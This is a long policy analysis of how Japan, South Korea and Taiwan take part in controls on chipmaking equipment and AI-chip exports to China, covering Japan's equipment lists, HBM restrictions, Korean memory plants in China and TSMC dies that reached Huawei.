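China imported more chipmaking equipment from Japan than from the Netherlands between 2020 and 2025, over $42 billion compared with roughly $35 billion, according to customs data that Tom's Hardware cites from Nikkei. But few Japanese machines are as hard to replace as ASML's, and most compete with American ones. Japanese companies were therefore well placed to take over the sales to China that the United States barred its own companies from making in October 2022.

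### What Japan supplies and what China can replace

Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese equipment maker, dominates the market for machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop the pattern after exposure. It also makes etching, deposition and cleaning machines, where it competes with Applied Materials and Lam Research. Screen Holdings specialises in cleaning machines and Kokusai Electric in deposition machines. All of these machines are used in the front end of production, where a factory builds circuits on the wafer. Advantest's testers and Disco's cutting and grinding machines are used in the back end, which turns the finished wafer into packaged chips.

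Chinese toolmakers are supplying a growing share of the front-end and back-end equipment that China buys. The Japanese research company MIR estimates that domestic machines rose from 10 per cent of China's front-end purchases by value in 2021 to 21 per cent in 2025, and from 19 to 36 per cent of back-end purchases. 齐 (2026) relays these figures from Nikkei Asia in *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%*. Naura, which makes etching and deposition machines, rose from eighth place among the world's toolmakers in 2022 to fifth in 2025, one place behind Tokyo Electron, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). Etching and deposition machines are therefore probably the Japanese products that China can replace most easily.

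These shares don't show how good the Chinese machines are. They also hide any chokepoints that remain.

Japanese companies also make about half of the world's silicon wafers and most high-end photoresist. Photoresist keeps for only months, so buyers can't stockpile it for years. A Japanese ban on photoresist would therefore hurt Chinese factories much sooner than a ban on machines, which keep working after sales stop. China would probably also retaliate much sooner.

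### The 23 kinds of equipment

On 31 March 2023, two months after reaching an understanding with the United States and the Netherlands, Japan published a draft list of 23 kinds of equipment that would need an export licence. The final rules took effect on 23 July. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) explains that the legal change was small. A 1949 law already let the government license exports, and an order under that law already had a heading for chipmaking equipment. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) only had to add specifications under that heading, which raised the number of categories from 10 to 33.

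According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, 11 of the 23 new items are for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The new items do not include photoresists or silicon wafers.

Press reports said the controls targeted logic chips at roughly 10 to 14 nanometres and below, but METI defined the items by the physical properties of the machines. One item covers wet-etching machines that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as readily as silicon, a step needed to make the newest transistor designs. Another covers machines that can fill gaps between metal wires less than 25 nanometres wide and more than 50 nanometres deep. An exporter can check these limits without knowing what the customer will make. But a company can also design a machine to fall just short of them, as Nvidia did with its chips after October 2022.

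For lithography, METI took the Wassenaar formula and lowered its constant from 0.35 to 0.25. A machine using light of 193 nanometres or longer needs a licence if

0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture ≤ 45 nanometres.

An immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35 gives 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36, so the list covers it. A dry machine focuses light through air, so its aperture can't exceed 1 and its result can't fall below 0.25 × 193, or about 48. The new constant therefore separates modern immersion machines from dry ones almost exactly. Japan's list covered older immersion machines more than a year before the Dutch government extended its licensing to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

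Five of the 23 items concern only EUV production, including pellicles (the thin covers that keep dust off EUV masks) and machines that coat wafers with EUV photoresist. China had no EUV machines in production, so controlling these items had little effect on Japanese companies' sales in 2023. The controls could matter more later, because China would need much of this equipment to make chips with an EUV machine of its own. The list does not include Tokyo Electron's ordinary coating machines, which are used with DUV lithography.

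### Why the rules do not name China

Japan's rules apply to every destination, including the United States, and Yasutoshi Nishimura, then the trade minister, said that Japan did "not have one particular country in mind". CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* suggests that both governments avoided naming China to reduce the risk of retaliation. Japan also had a legal reason, because its law allows controls for the sake of international peace and security, which is easier to argue from the danger of the equipment than from a dispute with one country. China had also complained to the World Trade Organization that the US controls were discriminatory, and a rule for all destinations is harder to challenge on that ground.

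According to *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), Japanese exporters can use bulk licences with simplified procedures for 42 countries and territories. For about 160 others, including China, they need an individual licence, which METI refuses if it sees a risk of military use.

Nakagawa and colleagues describe an exception that lets an exporter apply for a special bulk licence to supply the same Chinese customer repeatedly, provided the two have a continuing business relationship. The more of these licences METI grants, the less the rule burdens established customers, because METI reviews each machine separately when the exporter has no bulk licence.

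According to a July 2023 Reuters report cited by CSIS, Japan would not apply a presumption of denial, which the United States generally applies to controlled sales to China. Hamamoto writes that applications for advanced equipment still face a high bar in practice. As with the Dutch licences, how strict the control is depends on decisions that the published rules do not show.

### What Japan has added since

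Japan has tightened its rules several times. In September 2024 it added controls on scanning electron microscopes and on technology for designing or making gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. It also changed some equipment thresholds to keep pace with other countries' controls, according to Baker McKenzie (2024).

In January 2025, METI proposed adding a larger set of 21 items to its export control list. The controls took effect on 28 May and cover quantum computers, mask-writing machines and nanoimprint lithography machines, which stamp a pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it. CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* also lists tighter rules on testing equipment, design software and materials.

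Since October 2025, Japan's catch-all controls, which apply to goods outside the list, have required exporters of ordinary chips and inspection equipment to check who will use them and for what. METI also extended its End User List to 835 organisations and for the first time included some because of concerns about conventional weapons. In February 2026 it closed a loophole for programmable chips, which had escaped control when a manufacturer built them into a larger product. Hamamoto found no further change to these controls by 6 November 2026, though METI had opened a consultation on another package that would reword an entry for oscilloscopes.

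### Where the US rules go further

The two countries' equipment lists are fairly similar. The larger gaps are in what each government controls beyond its list.

| Subject | US rule | Japanese rule |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion lithography | Licence required | Licence required |
| Advanced deposition and etching machines | Licence required, generally with a presumption of denial | Licence required, with no presumption of denial reported |
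| Unlisted machines for an advanced Chinese chip factory | Licence required because of the end use | Licence required only if there is a weapons or military concern |
| Components for a Chinese toolmaker | Licence required for specified uses and companies | Mostly free unless the component is listed or there is a weapons or military concern |
| Named companies | Entity List includes Huawei, YMTC and Naura | End User List covers organisations linked to weapons |
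| Servicing and engineers' help | Americans need a licence to support advanced chip production | Covers technology and software for listed machines, but not general support for chip production |
| Production by foreign subsidiaries | Covered in many cases by the foreign direct product rule | No equivalent rule |

Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export controls, identified three of these gaps in February 2023 testimony to the US Senate, which CSIS quotes. He said the deal with Japan and the Netherlands would not cover their citizens' support for advanced chip production, individual Chinese companies, or the production of chipmaking equipment in China.

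Japan's controls have a gap in servicing, so a Japanese engineer needs no licence to repair an unlisted etching machine in an advanced Chinese factory. Providing instructions for using a listed machine does need a licence, because Japan controls that technology along with the machine.

Components may matter more in the long run. Nearly all of the 23 items are complete machines, so a Japanese company can often sell pumps, valves or ceramic parts to a Chinese company that builds its own machines. These sales help Chinese toolmakers replace Japanese machines later.

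Without a foreign direct product rule, companies can avoid a country's export controls by moving production abroad, as happened with an earlier Japanese control. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride and some other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, where the control did not apply, according to World Bank research cited by CSIS. The same legal gap exists for chipmaking equipment, although production of complicated machines is harder to move than production of chemicals.

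### Did Japanese companies backfill American sales?

China bought heavily from foreign chipmaking equipment suppliers before the Japanese and Dutch controls began. Its equipment imports reached $5 billion in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most came from Japan and the Netherlands. Purchases stayed high afterwards. CSIS reports that around half of Japan's equipment sales in the first three quarters of 2024 went to China.

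Tokyo Electron made roughly a quarter of its sales in China in the year to March 2023. The share rose to 50 per cent by April to June 2024, a year after the controls, and then fell steeply.

| Company | Sales to China |
|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | 50% of its total in April–June 2024, 34% in January–March 2025, 27% in January–March 2026 |
| Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai together | Down nearly 20% in the year to March 2026 |
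| Advantest | Up about 20% in the same year |
| Disco | Up nearly 10% in the same year |
| All five | ¥1.47 trillion in the same year, down 12% |

The yearly changes come from Nikkei Asia's analysis, as reported by 齐 and TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026). Both give the combined fall, which was the first on record, as 10 per cent.

Chinese demand and stockpiling could explain most of the growth in Tokyo Electron's sales to China up to 2024, although the rise in Japanese sales looks like backfilling because it followed US restrictions on American rivals. ASML's sales to China more than tripled in those years, even though it had no American sales to take over. The comparison is imperfect because ASML had a backlog of orders.

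American companies also kept a large business in China. Lam Research made 43 per cent of its sales there in the quarter to September 2025 and 35 per cent a year later, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). Lam's share should have been much lower if Japanese companies had taken over most American sales. The American and Japanese companies also weakened together in 2025, whereas backfilling would have pushed them in opposite directions. TrendForce reports that Applied Materials blamed China for a poor forecast as Tokyo Electron's China share fell.

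In December, Fortune (2023) reported that Tokyo Electron was seeing strong Chinese demand for older types of equipment, which neither government had restricted. This is further evidence that a general rise in demand explains the Japanese figures better than backfilling does. But company totals can't rule out backfilling at particular factories, especially those that Japanese companies are allowed to supply but American companies are not. Testing for that would require sales figures for each type of machine and each customer.

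The fall since 2024 came instead from Chinese toolmakers taking a larger share of the market. China's equipment market was flat in 2025 at 49.3 billion dollars, so weaker Chinese demand alone does not explain foreign companies' lost sales. In the backfilling formula, b is rising because of suppliers that neither Washington nor Tokyo can regulate.

Tokyo Electron has hardly suffered. In October 2026 it forecast that operating profit would rise by 87 per cent to 1.17 trillion yen, driven by AI demand, according to Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026). Strong demand elsewhere means Japan can afford to lose Chinese sales more easily than in 2023, though a slump would change that.

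### American pressure

The United States has shaped Japan's export controls before. In 1987 American intelligence discovered that Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union equipment for milling submarine propellers, in breach of Western controls. Japan rewrote much of its export control system under US pressure, and it issued the 2023 list under the same law.

US officials and members of Congress asked Japan to do more during 2024. In October, Moolenaar and his Democratic counterpart on the House China committee wrote to Japan's ambassador demanding "urgent action" on equipment sales. When the United States extended its controls in December and partly exempted Japan, the consultancy The Asia Group expected new Japanese controls in exchange (*Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes*, 2024). METI proposed its 21 items the following month. The timing is good evidence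 that American pressure helped produce them.

There is much less evidence that tariffs influenced Japan's controls. In February 2025, President Trump and Shigeru Ishiba, then Japan's prime minister, agreed to "continue discussions" on aligning export controls, among other policies. In July the two countries reached a trade deal that set a 15 per cent US tariff on most Japanese goods, and Japan promised 550 billion dollars of investment in the United States. By then the controls on the 21 items were already in force. The government had also issued the new catch-all rules, which grew out of a METI report of April 2024, according to Baker McKenzie. The July deal therefore can't have caused these controls, though tariffs may still have made Japan less willing to resist American requests.

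### Chinese pressure

China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licenses on 3 July 2023, less than three weeks before Japan's controls began. The requirement applied worldwide, and Japan still went ahead with its controls.

A more specific threat became public in September 2024, when Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had warned Japan of severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that China might cut off minerals that carmakers need. Japan still proposed the 21 items four months later. The threat might be one reason it did not add a broad control on servicing. METI also lacked a ready legal instrument for one, because Japan's services controls apply only to weapons of mass destruction.

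China began putting much more pressure on Japan, for reasons unrelated to chips, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament on 7 November 2025 that Japanese forces might act if China blockaded Taiwan. China demanded that she retract the remark, and she refused. In January 2026 China restricted exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses. Chavez (2026), in *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*, notes that China did not specify which goods. China later placed dozens of Japanese organisations on export control and watch lists.

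China's exports of some minerals to Japan fell drastically. Johnson and Yoshida (2026) report in *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* that Japan received 18 tonnes of Chinese yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier. As of June, China had exported no dysprosium or terbium to Japan that year, and none of some intermediate forms of tungsten. Dysprosium and terbium go into strong magnets for electric cars. Exports of light rare earths continued normally. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) describes the curbs as apparently designed to hurt Japan without provoking the United States.

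Japanese companies have found partial substitutes. Mitsubishi Materials now gets about 70 per cent of its tungsten feedstock from recycling, which Japanese metal companies turned to after China cut off rare earths in 2010. Yttrium is a more immediate problem for chips because toolmakers use it in their equipment. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Japanese officials had asked the US to help persuade China to ease the curbs, amid warnings that a shortage could disrupt car, defence and chip production within months (EconoTimes, *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning*, 2026). In November a group of former officials and other experts warned that Japan might have to ration rare earths among industries if the curbs continue (유, *中 수출 규제 지속 땐 日 경제 비상사태*, 2026).

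Since 8 September 2026, China has also required importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used to form thin films on chips, to pay deposits of up to 99.2 per cent during an anti-dumping investigation. Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade that chipmakers use, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports of key* (2026). The deposits therefore raise costs for Chinese chipmakers too, while protecting Chinese suppliers of the chemical from Japanese competition.

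Japan has not withdrawn any chip controls in response. The rule on programmable chips took effect in February 2026, during the dispute. China says it aims to prevent Japan's "remilitarization", according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026), so the dispute is a weak test of whether mineral curbs could force Japan to relax its equipment controls.

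The pressure may still have discouraged new controls. Japan has made no major addition to its list of controlled chipmaking equipment since May 2025. But that pause began before Takaichi's remarks and continued while the United States was also holding back some controls under its truce with China.

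## South Korea: high-bandwidth memory and factories in China

South Korea has not adopted chip controls like those of Japan and the Netherlands, although two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In December 2024 the United States claimed jurisdiction over Korean-made HBM and restricted its sale to Chinese buyers. Both companies also run large factories in China that use American chipmaking tools, so the US and Chinese governments can each harm their business.

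### Why AI chips need high-bandwidth memory

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on a single H200, which can read 4,800 gigabytes per second from its memory. Reading the parameters once takes

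70 ÷ 4,800 ≈ 0.0146 seconds,

so the chip can't write more than about 69 tokens a second for one user. The calculations themselves, roughly two per parameter, take less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The processor spends more than 99 per cent of its time waiting for data. Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, since one reading of the parameters then does for all of them, but each user's conversation takes up more memory.

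HBM shortens the time a processor spends waiting for data because it has far more connections to the processor than ordinary memory does. Grunewald and Akula (2026) write in *High-Bandwidth Memory* that SK Hynix produced the first HBM chip in 2013, after working on the design with the American company AMD. Every major maker of AI chips now uses HBM, including Huawei. A ban that applied only to Micron, the one American supplier, would still have let Chinese companies buy from the two Korean suppliers.

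### The US rule of December 2024

BIS announced the HBM controls on 2 December 2024. It wanted to slow China's production of its own AI chips, which relied on imported HBM. The rule measures a stack's "memory bandwidth density", which is

bandwidth (gigabytes per second) ÷ area (square millimetres),

and requires a licence above 2. A typical stack of the HBM3 generation moves about 819 gigabytes a second and covers about 121 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.8. According to BIS, every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. BIS used density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let designers use a larger number of smaller stacks.

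The rule applies to Korean memory through the advanced-computing version of the foreign direct product rule. Samsung needs a US licence to send HBM from Korea to a Chinese chip designer, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. If the buyer in China belongs to a company headquartered elsewhere, BIS presumes approval. As with AI chips, the licence requirement also covers Chinese companies' operations abroad.

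BIS made a narrow exception for stacks with a density below 3.3. That covers some HBM2, a generation of memory that Korean companies first sold in 2016 and the Chinese company CXMT was making by early 2026. The seller must ship directly to the packaging site, without a distributor. Unless a US or allied company does the packaging, the finished chips must return to the seller before they go to the customer.

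The rule doesn't cover HBM already joined to a processor, and BIS controls the combined chip according to its processing performance. Grunewald and Akula write that several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited this in late 2024 and early 2025 by loosely attaching Samsung HBM to very simple processors so that Chinese buyers could remove the memory. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) infer from the companies' return to normal revenues that this trade has stopped. This evidence is indirect and doesn't rule out smuggling through other companies.

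The same rule extended US jurisdiction over foreign chipmaking equipment but exempted exports from certain countries. BIS's *Revisions/Additions to: Advanced Computing & SME Rule* (2024) lists 33 of them, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany but not South Korea. BIS chose countries that belonged to the international control agreements and had "the authority to control key SME [semiconductor manufacturing equipment] items of concern". A country not on the list can get an exemption for some of the most advanced tools by adopting equivalent controls.

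Allen and Goldston write that the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to Korean equipment and HBM because it judged that South Korea lacked equivalent controls. But BIS exempted only equipment from listed countries, not memory. A place on the list would have helped Korean toolmakers such as Hanmi, which makes machines for bonding HBM stacks, but would not have allowed Samsung to sell HBM to China.

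Japan also influenced the HBM controls. BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List in December 2024 but left out CXMT, the Chinese company most likely to produce HBM in volume. Grunewald and Akula attribute the omission to extensive Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron. South Korea, whose memory makers compete with CXMT, had more to gain than Japan from a CXMT listing.

### The stockpile

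Chinese companies had about nine months' warning from the US government that HBM controls were coming, and BIS then gave companies until 31 December to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in the month between the announcement and that deadline, out of 11.4 million it supplied in total. Other suppliers and routes bring the estimated total to 13 million. Samsung had struggled to win orders from Western designers of AI chips, so Chinese customers were especially valuable to it.

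Most of these sales were probably legal, since the licence requirement for HBM had not yet taken effect. But Huawei was already subject to stricter US rules, and Patel and colleagues write that other Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei.

Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, uses eight stacks. The stockpile could therefore supply

13,000,000 ÷ 8 = 1,625,000 chips,

which matches the figure of 1.6 million that SemiAnalysis gives. This assumes that all the stacks go into 910Cs and that none are lost in packaging. Grunewald and Akula assume in their own forecast of Chinese production that 70 per cent of packaged chips work. At that rate the stockpile yields about 1.14 million working chips, if a failed chip takes its eight stacks with it. The real number of 910Cs is probably lower, because Baidu bought some of the memory and Huawei also used HBM in its older 910B.

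The estimate of 13 million stacks is uncertain. Grunewald and Akula give the same total but attribute all of it to Samsung. CSIS learned from industry sources that Huawei believed its HBM stock would last a year, according to TrendForce. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If the other chips use four stacks each, a year's production would need about 5.8 million stacks, less than half the SemiAnalysis total. That total and Huawei's one-year estimate could both be right if Huawei was planning for higher production or other companies held much of the stock.

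The 7 million stacks from December 2024 alone would be enough for up to 875,000 910Cs, more than all the Ascend chips that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship in 2025. Either a Korean licence requirement or an earlier American deadline could have stopped those shipments. Grunewald and Akula want BIS to give much less notice in future, even if it loses some allied support as a result.

The control began to matter more as China's stockpile shrank. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, after which memory would limit Huawei's output more than processors would. They forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, while Grunewald and Akula's best guess for all Chinese manufacturers is about 7 million. During the 2025 trade talks, China asked the United States to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to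 lithography machines, which is good evidence that the HBM controls were hurting China.

### Korean factories in China

Samsung makes NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, in the Chinese city of Xi'an. SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian and DRAM, the working memory of computers, in Wuxi. In October 2023 Reuters reported that Xi'an accounted for about 40 per cent of Samsung's NAND production and Wuxi for about 40 per cent of SK Hynix's DRAM production. These plants don't make HBM, so restricting them has little direct effect on China's supply of AI chips.

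The October 2022 controls nevertheless threatened the Korean plants in China, because BIS's end-use control covered advanced memory plants there regardless of who owned them. A memory maker has to keep upgrading its equipment to fit more data on each wafer. Without new tools, the Korean plants could have kept running for a while, but their costs would have risen relative to competitors' costs.

BIS gave both companies a one-year waiver. In October 2023 it replaced the waiver with a standing permission by updating their status as validated end-users (VEUs), in *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023). Under the VEU programme, BIS approves a site in advance, and suppliers can then ship specified goods there without a licence for each sale. BIS said it had worked closely with the Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supply, according to Export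 Compliance Daily (2025).

### The Micron request

In March 2023, while the waiver was in effect, China began a security review of Micron. In April, just before President Yoon Suk Yeol's state visit to Washington, the *Financial Times* reported that the White House had asked the South Korean government to urge Samsung and SK Hynix not to increase their sales in China if China banned Micron's products.

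In May, China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron chips. With its request, the US tried to make the ban hurt China too. If Samsung and SK Hynix replaced most of Micron's sales, China could punish an American company with almost no harm to itself.

The Korean government did not publicly agree to the request. A vice-minister for trade and industry said after the ban that Samsung and SK Hynix would decide for themselves. Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House China committee, wanted the United States to use the two companies' export permissions as leverage to stop them from replacing Micron's sales. But BIS made the permissions open-ended that October. Either the companies had held back enough to satisfy Washington, or the US government considered a stable memory supply more important.

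Nobody has published sales figures that establish how much of Micron's business the Korean companies took. They could easily have taken a lot, because memory makers had large unsold stocks in 2023. Micron's server business in China never recovered. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company planned to stop supplying Chinese data centres, and that Samsung, SK Hynix and Chinese memory makers had benefited from its absence.

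The request also shows a limit of the foreign direct product rule. BIS could have required licences for the Korean sales, but these were ordinary memory chips that Micron was still allowed to sell to China. A licence requirement would have restricted an ally's trade mainly to protect an American company's market share.

### From standing permission to annual licences

In August 2025 BIS called the VEU permissions a loophole and announced that it would withdraw them. Its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Samsung, SK Hynix's Wuxi operation and the Dalian plant from the list. The change took effect 120 days after publication, at the end of December, according to The Standard's *US makes it harder for SK Hynix Samsung to make chips*.

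BIS argued that the permissions gave foreign companies an advantage over American ones, which had no such permissions for plants in China. It said it would grant licenses to keep the existing plants operating, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology.

On 30 December, The Star's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025) reported that both companies had received annual licences for 2026. According to Cao's *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (2025), TSMC received one for its Nanjing plant and said it could obtain controlled American goods "without the need for individual vendor licenses". An annual licence therefore spares suppliers much of the same paperwork as VEU status. The main difference is that it expires, so memory makers, which plan equipment purchases several years ahead, now have to plan without knowing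 what BIS will allow the following year.

The withdrawal coincided with trade negotiations. In July 2025 the United States agreed to set a 15 per cent tariff on most Korean goods, and South Korea promised to invest 350 billion dollars. President Lee Jae-myung met Trump in Washington on 25 August, four days before BIS announced the withdrawal. In November the two governments published further terms, under which any US chip tariff on South Korea would be no worse than the tariff on a country with a comparable volume of chip trade. The terms did not include a Korean promise to copy US chip controls.

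BIS said in August, before the trade deal, that it would let the plants keep operating, which is enough to explain the annual licences. The deal may also have helped, since the licences followed about six weeks after it. The talks seem to have influenced the terms of Korean investment in the United States more than Korean export policy.

### Why Seoul has not adopted its own controls

According to Allen and Goldston, about 60 per cent of South Korea's chip exports in 2022, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China, including companies such as Apple that assemble products there. They attribute South Korea's caution to its dependence on exports and its fear of Chinese retaliation. After South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system, China retaliated by restricting group tourism to the country in 2017 and closing many of the supermarkets that the Korean company Lotte ran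 in China.

The law was also an obstacle until August 2024, because South Korea's Foreign Trade Act tied the control list to the four main international agreements, including Wassenaar. An amendment then added "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which may let the government control goods that a smaller group of countries has agreed on. When Allen and Goldston published their report in March 2025, South Korea still had not used the amendment to control advanced chip technology, and the remaining obstacle was mainly political.

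Leaving export controls on HBM to the United States also has a diplomatic advantage for South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix can tell Chinese customers that American law forbids the sale, and the Korean government does not have to defend a decision of its own. The Netherlands and Japan gave up this advantage when they introduced their own licensing requirements.

Critics of Seoul's approach can answer that Korean companies have already lost the HBM sales, so a matching Korean control would take little more business from them. For some advanced equipment, equivalent controls would also replace the US licence requirement with a Korean one, much as the Dutch government regained authority over licences for ASML's older immersion machines. This second argument is weaker for HBM, because BIS's rule has no provision for such an exchange.

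The better argument for a Korean HBM control is that it would help enforcement. A stack exported from Korea to an apparently harmless customer may end up with Huawei, and Korean customs officers and prosecutors can inspect records that BIS can't easily reach. Patel and colleagues call cooperation with South Korea essential for this reason. If Seoul were willing to share information, better enforcement of the American rule could provide some of the same benefit without a new Korean control.

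South Korea already controls chip technology strictly when its own companies' lead is at stake. Exporting any of 76 "national core technologies" requires government approval, and the government reviews foreign investment in the companies that hold them. In September 2024, Korean police arrested two former Samsung employees for allegedly stealing trade secrets, reportedly worth $3.2 billion, for a Chinese chipmaker. But a ban on HBM sales can weaken the lead that these rules protect, because it gives CXMT, a future competitor of Samsung and SK Hynix, a protected market in which to improve.

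China's need for Korean memory should limit its retaliation. When it banned Micron, it could still buy from Samsung and SK Hynix, and it would have far fewer alternatives if it also cut those companies off. But it could pressure their factories or restrict mineral exports, as it has done with Japan. Seoul's caution is therefore reasonable, though the risk of retaliation is a better reason to avoid broad new controls than to avoid helping enforce HBM controls.

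### The position in 2026

The memory shortage has greatly reduced the revenue South Korea loses to the HBM ban. SK Hynix and Samsung can sell all the HBM they make to customers outside China, whereas in 2024 Samsung had stacks that few Western companies wanted. If South Korea adopted its own control now, the companies would lose almost no sales in the short run, but their losses could become large if demand for AI chips fell.

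The shortage has also raised the value of the factories in China. Memory makers have moved production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, and Grunewald and Akula cite an estimate that DRAM prices rose by 50 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. If BIS stopped these factories from getting tools, memory supply would tighten worldwide, and Chinese memory makers could take some of their business.

In August, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades as US tool risks grow* (Wang, 2026) reported that both Korean companies were increasing equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027 to upgrade existing lines. These upgrades seem to conflict with BIS's statement that it would not license better technology. BIS may be applying its policy loosely, or the companies may be buying what they can before access gets worse.

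BIS has been stricter about expansion. SK Hynix wanted more American equipment for Dalian, partly to earn money for two NAND plants that its US subsidiary Solidigm planned to build in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion. The US government withheld approval. In early December, Solidigm gave up its option to lease the land, according to *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), which cites Reuters.

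Chinese analysts quoted in the state-owned Global Times argue that US controls are cutting off money for the investment that Washington wants. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a spokesperson for New York's governor also blamed the federal government. The plan also faced a year-end deadline for tax incentives, according to Wang's *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (2026). Solidigm says it is still considering sites around the world. The US government could have approved the equipment in exchange for the New York plants, but that would have meant more memory production in China, which BIS had said it would not license.

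By 9 December 2026 the United States had not yet issued Samsung and SK Hynix their annual licences for 2027, according to *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (권, 2026). The annual defence bill would impose new limits on chipmaking equipment for China but exempt existing plants that foreign companies own and operate there. The two companies would still need annual licences. The US trade representative is also pursuing new tariffs on South Korea over alleged industrial overcapacity, though the current proposal excludes chips subject to a separate tariff law.

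China has another possible source of leverage over South Korean chipmakers. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly agreed to license YMTC's patents on bonding wafers together, a technique for making denser NAND. A Chinese draft rule would require Beijing's approval to export this technology, according to *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026). The draft also covers DRAM technology but not finished chips, so China could delay Korean companies' access to the bonding technique without interrupting its own chip sales.

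## Taiwan: contract manufacturing of AI chips

Nvidia and most other designers of leading AI chips depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, as Huawei did until 2020. The Dutch and Japanese equipment controls limit what Chinese foundries can make, but a Chinese company that can order chips from TSMC doesn't need a Chinese foundry, and it benefits from EUV machines that China can't buy. The equipment controls therefore work only if TSMC also refuses orders from customers whose access to advanced chips the controls are meant to limit.

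### How the United States cut off Huawei in 2020

In 2019 TSMC was making the Ascend 910A, an AI chip, for Huawei. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List that May, but TSMC kept supplying it for another year. TSMC's chips were foreign-made, so US jurisdiction depended on the de minimis rule, and TSMC judged that its chips contained too little controlled American content to need a licence.

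In May 2020 BIS issued a new version of the foreign direct product rule. A chip that Huawei had designed now needed a US licence if a foundry made it with American equipment, however much US content it contained. TSMC can't make advanced chips without American machines, so it stopped taking Huawei's orders. BIS let it finish chips already in production and ship them until mid-September. In August BIS extended the rule to chips designed by other companies, so that Huawei couldn't get around it by buying from a designer such as Taiwan's MediaTek.

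The rule hurt Huawei badly. CSIS reports that the company temporarily left whole lines of business and that its revenue fell by 23 per cent between 2019 and 2021, though other US restrictions contributed. TSMC hardly suffered. Huawei had provided about 14 per cent of its revenue in 2019, but other customers bought the capacity Huawei had used, and TSMC's sales rose by about 31 per cent in dollars in 2020.

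Huawei could not switch to Samsung, the only other foundry with comparable technology, because Samsung also uses American machines and the same rule applied to it. Huawei's remaining option was SMIC, and it did not sell a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor until August 2023. The Taiwanese government did not have to adopt any control of its own.

The four months' notice let Huawei stockpile chips. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to analyse them, later found a 5-nanometre TSMC chip in a laptop that Huawei began selling in late 2023. TechInsights dated the chip to around the third quarter of 2020, so it probably came from that stockpile, and TSMC could have shipped it legally. CSIS nevertheless counts the finding against TSMC's compliance record.

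### The dies that reached Huawei

A more serious case came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a processor die, the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, that TSMC had made. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. It alerted the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. According to CSIS, which cites reporting by *The Wire China*, Sophgo was transferring the chips to Huawei. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

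Estimates of the number of dies differ. Government officials told CSIS in early 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them. SemiAnalysis put the number at about 2.9 million. The 910B uses one die and the later 910C uses two, so the dies would be enough for 1 to 1.45 million 910Cs, before any losses in packaging. SemiAnalysis rates the 910C at about 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its total processing performance is therefore

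780 × 16 ≈ 12,500,

or about four-fifths of the H200's.

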